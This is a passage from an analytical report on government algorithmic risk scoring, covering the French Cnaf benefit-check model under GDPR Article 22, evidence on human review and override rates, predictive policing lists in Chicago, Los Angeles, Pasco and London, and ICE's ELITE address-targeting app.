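| 0.6 to 0.7 | 28% |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 54% |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 60% |
| 0.9 to 1 | 63% |

Cnaf emphasises that 37% of households in the top band were not checked. The claimants reply that Article 22 can apply even if not every high scorer is checked, and that the chance of a check rises with the score. They also object that the figures combine local offices with different cut-offs and different kinds of check.

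The minutes of Cnaf's working group support the claimants' case. They record that local offices check almost all of the highest-scoring 1% of files, because the software lists files in descending order of score. This is compatible with the 37% figure if the top band contains at least about 1.5% of all households and inspectors check far fewer people just below the very top.

The 37% is also poor evidence of human choice. An office with 100 files in the top band and time to check 63 could take them strictly in order and leave 37 unchecked, without anyone exercising judgment. Fixed rules can also exclude recently checked households, even those with very high scores. Cnaf required at least 12 or 18 months between checks, and planned to extend this to 24 months from March 2026.

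To show that inspectors really choose which files to check, Cnaf would need to count the files they opened, examined and dropped for a reason specific to the household. It could also set aside the households that its rules exclude and look at where the remaining unchecked files fall in each office's list. If they cluster at the bottom, the office probably ran out of time. If they are scattered through the list, inspectors may be using judgment.

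The working group warned of a real risk that, if the score determines the outcome, a court would treat the process as automated even though a person takes part. It took the 37% figure as a sign that the checks are not automatic, but recommended repeating the measurement once the 2026 model had been in use for a few months.

Selection can also influence how inspectors investigate a file. In a study that Cnaf commissioned, the sociologist Vincent Dubois found that inspectors tend to presume fraud when a file has been selected, and investigate accordingly. One official described colleagues who felt that if they had been sent to a case, there must be something to find. That presumption is badly founded, since only 7% of checks on files the model selected in 2024 led to a finding of fraud.

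The claimants also argue that if the score has no significant effect on who is checked, Cnaf has no need to process millions of people's data to calculate it, and the GDPR forbids unnecessary processing. Cnaf could reply that a score can improve the choice of files enough to be useful and still leave many of the choices to inspectors.

For the top 1%, the evidence is much like that in SCHUFA, where a bad score nearly always led to refusal. It is weaker for households further down the list. A court could hardly hold that the same formula produces a decision about one household but not about its neighbour, so it will probably have to judge the system as a whole. Since most of the checks seem to be on households near the top, the claimants have the stronger argument on this point.

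### Is a check a significant effect?

Cnaf told the court that a check merely means having to answer an inspector's requests. The Défenseur des droits, France's human-rights ombudsman, disagreed in an October 2025 opinion to the court. The ombudsman said checks cause worry, intrude on private life, and can stigmatise people by making them feel under suspicion.

The claimants describe on-site checks, in which an inspector can enter the home, read any document there and question the neighbours. They say most checks from the risk model are of this type, but according to Cnaf's figures for 2024, the share is a third. The other two-thirds look less like a legal effect, at least when the household only has to send in a few documents. But if about 63% of the highest scorers are checked within a year, and a third of those checks are on-site, a high scorer has roughly a one-in-five chance of a visit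 from an inspector, which still seems significant enough.

If the claimants win on all these points, Cnaf will need a law that authorises its automated decisions. France has such a law for individual administrative decisions, subject to conditions, but the claimants argue that it doesn't apply because a score is not an administrative decision in French law. They can consistently argue that the score is still a decision in EU law, because the two legal systems define the word separately. To use the French exception, Cnaf would have to say that the score is an administrative decision, which it denies.

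### If Article 22 does not apply

Cnaf could win on Article 22 and still lose the case, because the claimants also allege disproportionate use of data and discrimination. Under French law, once claimants show facts that suggest discrimination, the agency must justify its conduct. Cnaf says only identified victims can rely on this rule, but the claimants cite judgments in which the EU's Court of Justice applied it to cases brought by associations.

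The ombudsman concluded that Cnaf had not shown that checking some protected groups more often was a necessary and appropriate way to protect public money. Cnaf has disputed the reliability of its own statistics department's study of who gets the highest scores. The claimants answer that the study covered all recipients, so sampling error can't explain its results.

Cnaf also defends its variables as indispensable for calculating benefits. An agency does have to know that a child is over 19 to work out what a family is owed. But moving the family up a list of people to investigate because of the child's age is a different use of that fact, and needs its own justification.

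Cnaf replaced the model while the case was under way. The claimants therefore added a fallback request that the court end the scoring from 1 January 2026, when the new model came into use. Otherwise Cnaf might defeat the challenge by pointing out that it no longer used the old model.

### The American test

US federal agencies apply a differently worded test. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that supervises federal agencies, set out this test in memorandum M-25-21 in April 2025. An AI system is "high-impact" under the memorandum if its output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on, for example, someone's civil rights or access to government services. Agencies must test such a system before using it, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators and offer people a way to appeal.

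On paper, this test covers more than Article 22. An output can be *a* principal basis for a decision without being the only one, and under the memorandum a system can be high-impact whether or not a human oversees the decision. But each agency decides whether its own system meets the test. The memorandum is also an instruction from the White House to agencies, so a person an agency selects can't sue merely because officials misapplied it. The same test determines how the government classifies ELITE, the map-based immigration tool.

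Both tests give agencies a reason to describe a tool as mere support. An agency can say that the tool only organises information, that an official weighs its output with other factors, and that the real decision comes later. Each statement can be true even when the score determines nearly every outcome.

Suppose software sorts 1,000 files by score and an official has time to read the top 100. She drops ten because the records are obviously wrong and sends the other 90 to investigators. The agency can truthfully say that a person reviewed every selection and rejected a tenth of the software's suggestions. But nobody read the other 900. If the agency had shuffled the scores at random, she would have read only about nine of those 90 files. The score therefore determined about nine-tenths of the selections.

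An agency could run that test on its own records. The results would be better evidence of whether a score is a principal basis for selection than a statement that officials take all relevant factors into account.

### How officials use advice

Officials might defer to software too much, ignore it, or follow it only when it confirms what they already think. The political scientists Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested two of these possibilities in three Dutch experiments, reported in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023). Participants making decisions about teachers' contracts received a prediction of each teacher's performance, along with other evidence that the prediction might be wrong. Some learned that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert.

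| Participants | Deferred more to an algorithm than to an expert? | Deferred more when advice matched a group stereotype? |
|---|---|---|
| 605 | No evidence | Not tested |
| 904 | No evidence | Yes |
| 1,345 civil servants | No evidence | No evidence |

This is sometimes good news for agencies, but not as good as it seems. The experiments compared two sources of the same advice, so they would have shown no difference if people trusted both too much. They also involved imaginary teachers, and participants had no backlog or manager asking for results.

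Another worry, from the second experiment, is that reviewers will correct scores about some groups and accept them about others. Civil servants in the third experiment didn't do this. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest this was because the study took place soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which had made them more alert to discrimination. That may be right, but the experiment doesn't show whether the scandal or some other difference between civil servants and the earlier participants explains the result. If the scandal was the cause, the effect could fade.

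*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), by Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova, gives a more favourable picture, based on real decisions at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. A technical fault had sometimes caused the software to show staff the wrong risk score. Staff didn't know about the fault, but they were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong. They had heard the caller's account and could look up the family's records, so they had other reasons to doubt the score.

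Human review has had mixed results at enforcement agencies. Michigan's investigators probably caught some of the computer's false fraud findings, but at DUO the officials who chose among high-scoring students greatly widened the disparity the score had produced.

### Green's case against oversight rules

The policy scholar Ben Green surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms for *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Some prohibit fully automated decisions, some require that officials be free to depart from the software's advice, and some require their involvement to be meaningful. Green makes two objections:

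1. The evidence suggests that people generally can't do what these policies ask of them, such as spotting a bad prediction or correcting an algorithm's bias.
2. The policies nevertheless make it acceptable to use flawed algorithms, because they give a false sense of security and let agencies and vendors shift blame to the official who approved the result.

The second objection depends partly on the first, because the reassurance would be justified if reviewers reliably caught errors. In the Allegheny study, reviewers sometimes did catch errors, so the first objection is too strong as a claim about all human review. But it is still a problem for an agency that has never tested its own reviewers.

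Green proposes that an agency should have to justify using the algorithm at all, and show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works, before the public reviews the plan. He doesn't conclude that agencies should remove the humans. His proposal rightly puts the burden of proof on the agency. In Amsterdam's Smart Check pilot, an official checked every application the system flagged, and the pilot still led to more investigations than the old method.

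The Conseil d'État took a similar view of token review long before the Cnaf case. A Conseil report on digital technology and fundamental rights recommended confirming that human intervention in a decision must be real and not just formal, according to *Question écrite n° 67500*, Le Ray's parliamentary question about the government's plans. The recommendation doesn't bind judges, but it makes it harder to argue that any human involvement is enough.

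### One button to accept

The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend which migrants' cases officials should act on. The campaign group Privacy International obtained manuals and other documents about it under freedom-of-information law. According to The Guardian's *AI tool could influence Home Office immigration decisions, critics say* (2024), officials who reject a recommendation have to write an explanation and tick boxes for the reasons, while those who accept one click a button and confirm that other systems are up to date. The Home Office says the tool follows rules and only helps to prioritise work, and that an official considers every recommendation on its merits.

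The Home Office may require written reasons only for rejections because these show where the tool is going wrong, while reasons for thousands of routine acceptances might reveal very little. But the requirement also makes disagreeing with the tool slower than agreeing. If accepting takes ten seconds and rejecting takes five minutes, an official with 60 cases can accept them all in ten minutes, but rejecting 12 and accepting the rest would take over an hour. An official with a backlog and only mild doubts will probably accept.

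The Home Office could require officials to give a short reason whenever they accept or reject a recommendation, or for every rejection and a random sample of acceptances. Either rule would keep the useful information and remove most of the pressure to accept. The Home Office could also give officials credit for the time that rejections take. The manuals don't prove that officials rubber-stamp recommendations, and only tests of the tool in use could show how often they accept bad ones.

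British law has moved closer to the right test. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if no human is meaningfully involved in it, and anyone assessing that involvement must consider how far the decision relied on profiling. But the Act also loosens the general restriction on automated decisions, so a finding that human review was not meaningful has less effect than it would under Article 22.

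### A tool that could not recommend release

When US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) arrests someone, it uses a tool called the Risk Classification Assessment to assess whether the person is likely to abscond or endanger the public. Officers then decide whether to detain or release them. The tool could originally recommend either, but in 2017 ICE removed the recommendation to release, as Reuters reported in *Trump's catch-and-detain policy snares many who have long called U.S. home* (2018). After that, the tool could recommend detention or refer the case to a supervisor.

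Officers kept the power to release people but used it far less. According to figures in *Velesaca v. Decker*, a class action in New York, ICE's local office released about 47% of the people it rated low-risk between 2013 and June 2017, and about 3% from then until September 2019. In March 2020 a federal judge found that the detainees were likely to show that the office had adopted an unlawful policy of refusing release, and ordered it to consider cases individually.

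The change to the software can't explain the whole fall, because the administration had also ordered tougher enforcement and officers may have detained people whatever the software recommended. The case is still a warning against judging human review by officials' formal authority alone. The officers' authority to depart from the recommendation didn't change, so a law that required only that authority would not have been broken.

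*Manipulating Risk* (Evans and Koulish, 2020) describes earlier changes that also made the tool more likely to recommend detention. An agency that can change both the tool's recommendations and the policy can get its officers to agree with the tool without improving either.

### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer can improve a selection only if she has information that the model didn't use. If she sees only the same variables and the score, she may notice an impossible date but has little basis for deciding that a particular high scorer is an exception. HMRC's payroll check caught mistaken child-benefit suspensions because payroll records contained information that the flight data lacked.

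An inspector reviewing a score needs the original records, their dates, and evidence from outside the model, which may mean telephoning the claimant. She should also know which variables raised the score and how often people with similar scores turn out to have done nothing wrong. In the worked example of the benefits agency, 850 of the 1,000 people the model selected had no serious overpayment. An inspector who knows that will read a file differently from one who assumes there must be something to find.

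Suppose reviewers at that agency could drop 60% of those 850 people while keeping 90% of the 150 with serious overpayments. Investigators would then receive 475 files, and precision would rise from 15% to 28%. At half an hour a file, the review would take 500 hours. If a manager allowed only three minutes a file, it would take 50 hours but would probably catch only obvious mistakes.

A reviewer should have the authority to close a file without asking a supervisor, and to stop a whole batch when she sees the same fault repeatedly. She also needs protection if a file she closed for good reasons later turns out to contain an overpayment. If managers punish that mistake but ignore needless investigations, she has a strong incentive to pass files on for investigation.

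Even an excellent reviewer can't fully correct a ranking if she sees only the flagged files. She can spare someone the model wrongly placed at the top, but she never sees the people it wrongly placed at the bottom. An agency that wants review to catch those errors has to send her some low-scoring files as well.

### Why override rates mislead

Agencies often cite the share of recommendations that officials reject as proof that review is real. Critics cite a low share as proof that it isn't. The number can't support either claim alone. Let $e$ be the share of recommendations that are wrong, $c$ the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers reject, and $w$ the share of correct ones that they reject. Then

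$$\text{override rate} = e\,c + (1-e)\,w$$

and the share of outcomes that are wrong after review is

$$e\,(1-c) + (1-e)\,w$$

| | Wrong before review | Wrong ones rejected | Correct ones rejected | Override rate | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good tool, careful review | 5% | 90% | 0.5% | 5% | 1% |
| Bad tool, little review | 40% | 12.5% | 0% | 5% | 35% |
| Fair tool, careless review | 10% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 26% |

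The first two agencies override the tool at the same rate, but after review one is wrong in 1% of cases and the other in 35%. The third rejects four times as many recommendations as either, and its results are worse than if it had always followed the tool.

The override rate also depends on what the tool can recommend. Before ICE removed the option to recommend release, an officer who detained everyone would have overridden many recommendations. After the change, the same officer's override rate would have fallen to zero with no change in the officer's conduct.

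To find out what review adds, an agency has to estimate $e$, $c$ and $w$ separately. It can give a random sample of files to experienced staff who don't see the score or the first reviewer's choice, and compare the results. It can also add files with known errors to the ordinary workload and count how many reviewers catch. The second method is cheaper, but it tests only for the kinds of error that someone thought to plant.

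## Police lists and individual suspicion

A benefits inspector can usually open a file just because its score is high, but the law generally requires a police officer to have *individual suspicion*, based on facts about the particular person, before stopping someone in the street or making an arrest. Police forces in Chicago, Los Angeles, Florida and London have nevertheless drawn up lists of people they expected to be involved in crime, and sent officers to find them.

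### A list that is right 30% of the time

Suppose a police force has a list of 1,000 people, 300 of whom will commit a serious violent crime in the next 18 months. The figure is accurate, and it is the same for every ethnic group on the list. But nobody can tell which 300 they are, so the force plans to send an officer to all 1,000. The argument for acting on the list goes like this:

1. Police are never certain, so they have to act on probabilities.
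2. The law sometimes lets them stop or arrest people who are more likely than not to be innocent.
3. A 30% chance of serious violence is at least as good as the evidence behind many lawful stops.
4. Police may therefore treat a place on the list like that evidence.

The first premise is hard to deny. The second is plausible, although US courts have refused to put a number on suspicion. Whether the third holds depends on what the officer wants to do.

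US law does not require police to suspect someone before visiting them. The Supreme Court said in *Florida v. Jardines* (2013) that a police officer may knock on a front door because any visitor may, so one polite visit needs no justification from the list. But this permission covers only what an ordinary visitor would do, and repeated visits are a much heavier burden. If officers visited every week for 18 months, they would make about 54,600 visits to the 700 people who were never going to hurt anyone.

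A stop requires more. In *Terry v. Ohio* (1968), a Cleveland detective watched two men take turns walking past a shop window and peering in, about a dozen times in all. The Supreme Court upheld the stop and frisk because he could point to specific facts suggesting that they were about to commit a robbery. The 30% figure gives an officer no reason to think a crime is imminent. Spread evenly over 18 months, it amounts to a chance of about 1 in 1,800 on any given day. A defender of the list could answer that people who are likely to shoot someone probably carry guns on many other days. That may be true, but the force would have to test that prediction separately.

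*United States v. Sokolow* (1989) is the best precedent for the list's defenders. Drug agents stopped Andrew Sokolow at Honolulu airport after he had paid $2,100 for tickets from a roll of $20 bills, flown to Miami for only 48 hours and checked no luggage. His name also didn't match the listing for the phone number he had given. These facts fitted the agents' profile of a drug courier. The Supreme Court upheld the stop and said that facts don't lose their value as evidence because they also appear in a profile. The profile adds nothing to that value, since the agent must still state the facts and a court must weigh them. The agents knew what Sokolow had done on that trip, while an officer holding the list may know only that someone has a high score. Justice Marshall, dissenting, warned that applying a profile mechanically would dull officers' judgment.

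The argument is weakest for an arrest, which requires probable cause to believe that the person has committed a crime or is committing one. The main obstacle is that a forecast is about a crime that hasn't happened, rather than the size of the probability it gives. In *Maryland v. Pringle* (2003), police found cocaine in a car with three men in it, none of whom would say whose it was, and the Supreme Court allowed the arrest of one of them on reasoning that applied equally to the other two. The police there had evidence of a crime and a reason to connect each man to it.

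### Why a frequency is not enough

The legal scholar Frederick Schauer argues in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003) that all evidence is statistical in the end. We trust an eyewitness because eyewitnesses in similar conditions have usually been right. If so, the list's reliance on what other people did can't be a complete objection to it.

A better objection comes from David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher, who proposed in 2012 that good evidence should be sensitive to the truth. If the accused had been innocent, a reliable witness probably wouldn't have named him. But if one of the 300 decided tomorrow not to hurt anyone, and never did, he would still be on the list, because it is based on his age and past arrests and not on that decision, which matters most.

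The list still has some value despite this objection. Some entries may reflect recent conduct, such as threatening a neighbour with a gun, and an officer could cite that conduct directly. The list can also help a detective decide which leads to follow first, but it doesn't supply the missing facts when there are no leads.

### Four lists

Three US programmes have unusually detailed records. The City of Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) covers Chicago, the Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019) covers Los Angeles, and the Tampa Bay Times' *Targeted* covers Pasco County, Florida. In London, the Metropolitan Police set up a database called the Gangs Matrix after the 2011 riots. It rated people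 red, amber or green, as described in Privacy International's *UK Information Commissioner issues enforcement notice against Metropolitan Police Gangs Violence Matrix*.

| Programme | What put people on the list or raised their rank | Scale | What could follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago's Strategic Subject List | At first, past arrests alongside people who were later killed, or alongside their associates; later, age, arrests and being a victim of violence | 426 people in the 2013 pilot; 399,412 scored by 2018 | Home visits, offers of services, harsher charges after a new arrest |
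| Los Angeles's Operation LASER | Points for gang membership, parole or probation, violent-crime arrests, guns and police contacts | 637 people in the database by August 2018 | Letters, surveillance, door knocks, parole checks |
| Pasco County's "prolific offenders" | Points for arrests, including dropped charges, and for being a suspect; more for missed court dates or appearing in five police reports | 946 people from 2015 to 2020 | More than 12,500 checks, code citations, arrests |
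| London's Gangs Matrix | Arrests, convictions and intelligence, including social media | 3,806 people in October 2017 | Police attention, data passed to other organisations |

These lists were only partly algorithmic. In Pasco, a computer produced a pool of names every three months, and analysts then picked about 100 people by hand. The inspector general visited eight Los Angeles police areas. Five took informal suggestions from officers, and two didn't use the points at all. The database contained 112 people with no points.

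### Did the lists predict anything?

Chicago's police list did, to some extent, identify people at higher risk of being killed. *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016), a RAND evaluation of the 2013 pilot, found that people on the list were 233 times as likely to be killed in the following year as the average Chicagoan. But only three of the 426 people listed were killed, or 0.7%. The city had 405 homicides in that period, so the list missed more than 99% of the victims.

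The pilot model predicted who would be killed, but police used it to look for likely killers as well as likely victims. About 7% of those listed were shot or arrested for a shooting within a year. The developers later reported that 29% of the 400 people ranked highest by an improved version were involved in gun violence over 18 months. That is almost the same as the accuracy in the thought experiment, but "involved" includes being shot, so the share who shot someone must have been lower if any of them were only victims.

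Such a figure for the top 400 is weak evidence about the other 399,000 people with scores. Chicago scored everyone whom police had arrested in the previous four years, even for a non-violent misdemeanour, but left out people who had been shot and never arrested. It counted arrests that led to no charge or ended in acquittal, and it didn't update the scores between August 2016 and January 2019. One district commander believed that about 95% of the people with scores were gang members or associates, but the department's own data listed 16% as confirmed members.

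In Los Angeles, the records are too inconsistent to show whether the points predicted violence. The Tampa Bay Times reports that half of the 637 people had at most one arrest for a violent crime, but the inspector general's figure was 44%, and it covered only the 255 people with detailed points. Even the lower figure is a poor fit for a programme meant to find the most violent repeat offenders. There is no known test of the predictive accuracy of Pasco's scores. An arrest during a check could also raise a person's score, which creates the kind of feedback loop described earlier.

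### Did acting on the lists reduce harm?

Saunders and colleagues compared the 426 people on Chicago's list with similar people who weren't on it. Being on the list made no detectable difference to a person's chance of being shot or killed, and the citywide fall in homicides had begun before the pilot. But people on the list were 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting, an estimate based on only nine arrested people.

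The department told the researchers that officers looked through the list for suspects after a shooting. That seems a more likely explanation for the arrests than police attention provoking more shootings, which the researchers found little sign of. If the arrests were sound, the list helped to solve crimes, though the study didn't detect that it prevented any. This explanation would also mean that people became suspects because a model had identified them as potential murder victims.

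The pilot was a weak test of prevention because police did little with the list. Commanders received almost no guidance on using it, and more than two-thirds of the presentations that researchers observed at management meetings didn't mention the list. Most districts simply told officers to make contact with the people on it. Only one district sent a commander with someone from a non-profit to warn people of their risk and offer help.

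The Los Angeles programme's research partner credited it with cutting homicides in one police area from 36 to 16 in a year. But the programme also sent extra patrols to places with many gun crimes, so the effect of the list of people can't be separated from the effect of the patrols. Homicides in a single area can also vary a lot from year to year. In about 70% of the recorded attempts to check on or contact someone on the list, officers reported that they couldn't locate the person.

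The Pasco sheriff pointed to a fall in burglaries, larcenies and car thefts. The Tampa Bay Times found a similar fall in the seven largest neighbouring police jurisdictions, while violent crime rose only in Pasco. The harms are easier to see. Deputies went to the home of 15-year-old Rio Wojtecki at least 21 times in about five months, although he already had a juvenile probation officer and his only charges came from one episode of stealing motorised bicycles almost a year before he was listed. Deputies fined another teenager's mother $2,500 for keeping five chickens. A former corporal said his captain had told him to make people uncomfortable enough to want to move. Two parents welcomed the visits because they were having trouble with their children, but most of the 21 families interviewed found them unhelpful or unbearable.

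The Metropolitan Police says its Gangs Matrix "saved lives", according to BBC News' *Met Police remove 374 names from gangs matrix*. A 2018 review for the Mayor of London partly supported this, finding that people committed fewer recorded offences and were victims less often after police added them to the list. However, police tend to add people after an unusually bad period, and many would have had a quieter period afterwards anyway. To show that the list caused the improvement, the force would have needed a comparison group like RAND's.

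### Were they lawful?

The Pasco lawsuit came closest to a ruling on whether police may act on a list like this. A young woman on the list and three parents of listed teenagers sued the sheriff in 2021. Police had even less basis for suspecting the parents individually than in the thought experiment, because deputies visited and cited them over what their children might do.

In its *Order* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida found that the written policy was not unconstitutional on its face and that officers need only a legitimate police purpose to knock on a door. The judge left for trial the question of whether deputies had made a practice of unconstitutional checks, which would depend on how often they came, what they did and whether people felt free to end the encounter. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Taylor v. Nocco*, he had dismissed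 the plaintiffs' equal-protection claim in 2022 because they did not belong to a group that receives special protection.

The case settled in December 2024, just before the trial. *Settlement Agreement and Release* (2024) provides for a $105,000 payment and a promise never to return to a similar programme. It states that some checks, including night visits, went beyond the implied licence to knock and interfered with family life. The plaintiffs' lawyers call this an admission that the programme violated the Constitution (Wilson, 2024, *Case Closed*). The agreement gives them good grounds, but it also records that the sheriff denies liability. Since there was no trial, no court decided whether a high score could justify the checks.

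By then Pasco had replaced "prolific offenders" with "focused offenders". The new scheme uses no objective scoring and still allows checks, though not random ones. Removing the score doesn't solve the main problem, because an analyst's opinion that someone is likely to offend is no better a reason for repeated visits than a formula's score. The opinion may also be harder to challenge.

The approved Los Angeles police bulletin correctly warned officers that its contents could not justify a stop or an arrest "without additional specific facts", but only nine of the 16 areas that supplied bulletins used the approved format. One area's early bulletins told officers to stop the person, and later versions told them to "develop reasonable suspicion to do so". This reverses the order *Terry* requires, in which an officer must have the facts before choosing the person to stop. In Chicago, the inspector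 general was concerned, among other things, that someone might face harsher charges because of earlier arrests that had never led to a conviction.

In November 2018 the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data regulator, accepted that London's list, the Gangs Matrix, had a valid purpose but found that the police used it inconsistently and in breach of data-protection law. The force had failed to distinguish victims from perpetrators and had shared too much data, according to IAPP's *ICO finds MPS use of Gangs Matrix violates data protection laws*. The Independent reports that the list also had no equality assessment, although Amnesty International said that young black men and boys made up more than three-quarters of it.

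The regulator ordered the police to reform how they ran the Matrix but let it continue, and the police removed 374 people from it. A human-rights claim, brought with the campaign group Liberty, challenged the list itself. To settle the claim in 2022, the force accepted that the Matrix had breached the right to private and family life, and agreed to remove more than 1,000 people it had rated low-risk. In February 2024 it replaced the Matrix with a new list, the Violence Harm Assessment.

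### The German thresholds

US courts mostly examine what an officer did at the door or in the street. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court starts its review earlier, with the analysis of the data. In February 2023 it ruled on laws in Hesse and Hamburg that let police link their databases and search them automatically. Police in Hesse did this thousands of times a year with software from the US company Palantir, while police in Hamburg hadn't used the power.

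The court held that such an analysis interferes with everyone whose personal data it uses, even if police collected the data lawfully. Combining old records can reveal things about a person that no single record contained, so the analysis needs its own justification. How strong that justification must be depends on the data and methods the law allows. The court considered it an especially serious intrusion to use software that rates how dangerous individuals are.

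For a serious intrusion, the court requires two things:

1. The police must be protecting something especially important, such as life, physical safety, liberty or the security of the state.
2. There must be a sufficiently specific danger to it. Facts must point to an event that police can already identify in outline, with particular people involved. In terrorism cases, a person's own conduct can be enough if it shows a specific probability of an attack in the near future.

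A legislature can drop the second requirement only if it limits the data and methods so narrowly that the intrusion becomes much less serious. The Hesse and Hamburg laws allowed broad analysis to help prevent listed crimes, without requiring a specific danger. The court struck down Hamburg's provision and let Hesse keep a restricted version until the end of September 2023. Hesse passed a revised law that summer.

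The 30% list would almost certainly fail this test if police built it by searching all their records. Serious violence threatens life and safety, which meets the first requirement, but a high score doesn't identify an event. The German rule would therefore stop much of what happened in Chicago and Pasco before an officer visited anyone. Police could fairly object that they may need the analysis to discover the danger that would justify it.

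### The police's best case

By 2026 all four programmes had ended, and the EU had banned some predictions of individual crime. Ranking people continues under other names. In 2023 the Metropolitan Police launched V100, which uses the recorded severity of offences to rank the men the force considers most dangerous to women and girls. Amnesty International UK reported in 2025 that at least 11 British police forces had used tools that assess individuals. The same year, the campaign group Statewatch published documents about a Ministry of Justice project to predict which people with criminal records might kill. The ministry said the project was only for research.

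The police have a serious argument for such tools. A small number of people commit much of the serious violence, and many of them are also likely to become victims. Officers already decide whom to watch, often by reputation, and an outsider can at least test a written score. If a force knew that a man had a 30% chance of being involved in a shooting and did nothing, it would struggle to justify that to his family or the victim's family.

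The best evidence for this argument comes from focused deterrence, in which police and community workers warn people at high risk and offer them help. R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing, Part 6* cites a review of two dozen evaluations, most of which found clear reductions in violence. But Saunders and colleagues point out that the programmes in the earlier research they reviewed used police and community knowledge, not predictive software, to choose people. The evidence therefore supports warning people and offering them help more than it supports using a score to choose them.

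A force could use the 30% list in the same way with much less legal risk. It could send one visitor with an offer of a job or a safe place to stay, and remove anyone who stayed out of trouble from the list. For the 700 people who were never going to hurt anyone, a mistake would then mean an unwanted offer rather than deputies at the window late at night, as it could in Pasco.

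## Choosing whom to deport

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has less need than the police to predict conduct, because it can deport people for their immigration status alone. Its main difficulty is choosing whom to deport and finding them. The Pew Research Center estimated that the unauthorised population was 14 million in 2023, far more people than ICE can arrest.

Most people ICE arrested inside the country used to have a conviction or a pending charge. "At-large" arrests, made in streets, homes and workplaces instead of jails, rose from an average of 85 a day in December 2024 to 590 a day in October 2025, according to Senate testimony by Reichlin-Melnick (2025) of the American Immigration Council, an advocacy group. Even at the October rate, ICE would need about 65 years to arrest 14 million people this way.

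### A map of people and addresses

ICE officers use ELITE (Enhanced Leads Identification & Targeting for Enforcement), an app made by the software company Palantir, to look for people. Most of what the public knows about the app's functions comes from a leaked user guide. 404 Media described the guide in *‘ELITE’* in January 2026 and released a version of it later that month with *Here is the User Guide for ELITE*.

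According to the guide, an officer opens a map of people ICE may want to detain. She can filter it by categories including "Bios & IDs", "Location", "Operations" and "Criminality". She can pick people one at a time, or draw a shape on the map to see everyone inside it. She can also look up as many as 50 people at once by name, date of birth or Alien Number (the government's identifier for each immigrant). Selecting a person opens a dossier with these details, a photograph and an address. Supervisors approve selections before officers go out to make arrests.

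Each dossier also gives the source of the address. The guide's examples include the Department of Health and Human Services and the agency that handles immigration applications, as well as "CLEAR", which is probably a commercial database sold by Thomson Reuters.

A confidence score from 0 to 100 appears beside the address and depends on where the address came from and how recent it is. The guide's two examples are 98.95 and 77.25. The score is only about where a person lives, so someone with a score of 98.95 may be harmless and may even have a legal right to stay. The guide reminds officers to "confirm removability" before they act.

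A reliable address score would help ICE and also protect people, because officers with an old address may turn up at the home of a family with no connection to the case. But a score with two decimal places isn't necessarily accurate. ICE could test the score by visiting a sample of addresses that score about 77 and counting how often the person lives there. If the score is a true probability, that should be about 77% of the time. *From Records to Raids* (Engelberg-Nolan, Haberman and Brosnan, 2026) found no public information on ELITE's accuracy.

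### How an address becomes a priority

In December 2025, a deportation officer identified in court records as JB testified about a raid in Woodburn, Oregon. JB compared ELITE to Google Maps and said it shows how many people are in an area and how likely they are to be there. JB said officers go to "a more dense population" and wouldn't bother with a single pin with a 10% likelihood.

If the scores are probabilities, the number of people an area should contain is simply their sum:

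$$\text{expected people} = p_1 + p_2 + \dots + p_n$$

Suppose a team can visit one of two places. The first is the last known address of a man convicted of armed robbery, with a score of 30. The second is an apartment complex with 25 people on the map, none of them convicted of anything, and an average score of 70. The team can expect to find 0.3 people at the first and 17.5 at the second. If its managers judge it by the number of arrests, the team will choose the apartments on the basis of a score that doesn't measure how dangerous anyone is.

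Address quality may also influence selection in a way that has little to do with enforcement. People who deal openly with the government give it a recent address when they renew their health coverage or file an immigration application. If the score works as the guide describes, they will tend to be easier to select than people who avoid officials.

An officer can presumably use the "Criminality" filter to leave people without convictions off the map. Another filter is for "Special Operations", which the guide defines as groups of people "specifically targeted by Leadership for action". In that case, an official's decision about which group to pursue directly sets the priority, and an outsider would need to see that decision to challenge it.

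### The case for targeting, and the arrest figures

Palantir justifies its work by saying that better data would help ICE focus its efforts. According to leaked company material published by 404 Media, its first three-week project aimed to locate people who already had a final order of removal and to "increase focus on the most serious criminals". ELITE could be used that way, and a government that has obtained a removal order after a full hearing has a good reason to want the person's current address.

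The arrest figures suggest that ICE is arresting a wider range of people. Reichlin-Melnick testified that at-large arrests of people with no criminal record used to be statistically rare and no longer are. Records from the Pacific Northwest show a similar shift away from arrests at jails. The UW Center for Human Rights' *New Data on PNW Immigration Enforcement Reveal Powerful Surge in Late 2025* (2026) used ICE arrest forms to count fewer than 250 arrests in a quarter in late 2024 and nearly 2,250 in the last three months of 2025. The forms omit some arrests, but the growth came from the category that includes street arrests.

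This doesn't show that ELITE caused the increase. ICE also added more than 12,000 employees, as Loftus reported in *ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App* (2026), and managers pressed for more arrests. In Woodburn, each team had a goal of eight a day. The government told a court in July 2025 that it had no national quota of 3,000 a day, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. A year later, ICE detained more than 10,000 people in five days after the White House pushed for a new daily target, according to New York Times reporting quoted in The UnPopulist's *ICE Arrested 10,000 People in Five Days*. Such pressure gives officers a reason to use ELITE to find crowded places, even if Palantir designed it to find particular people.

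### ImmigrationOS

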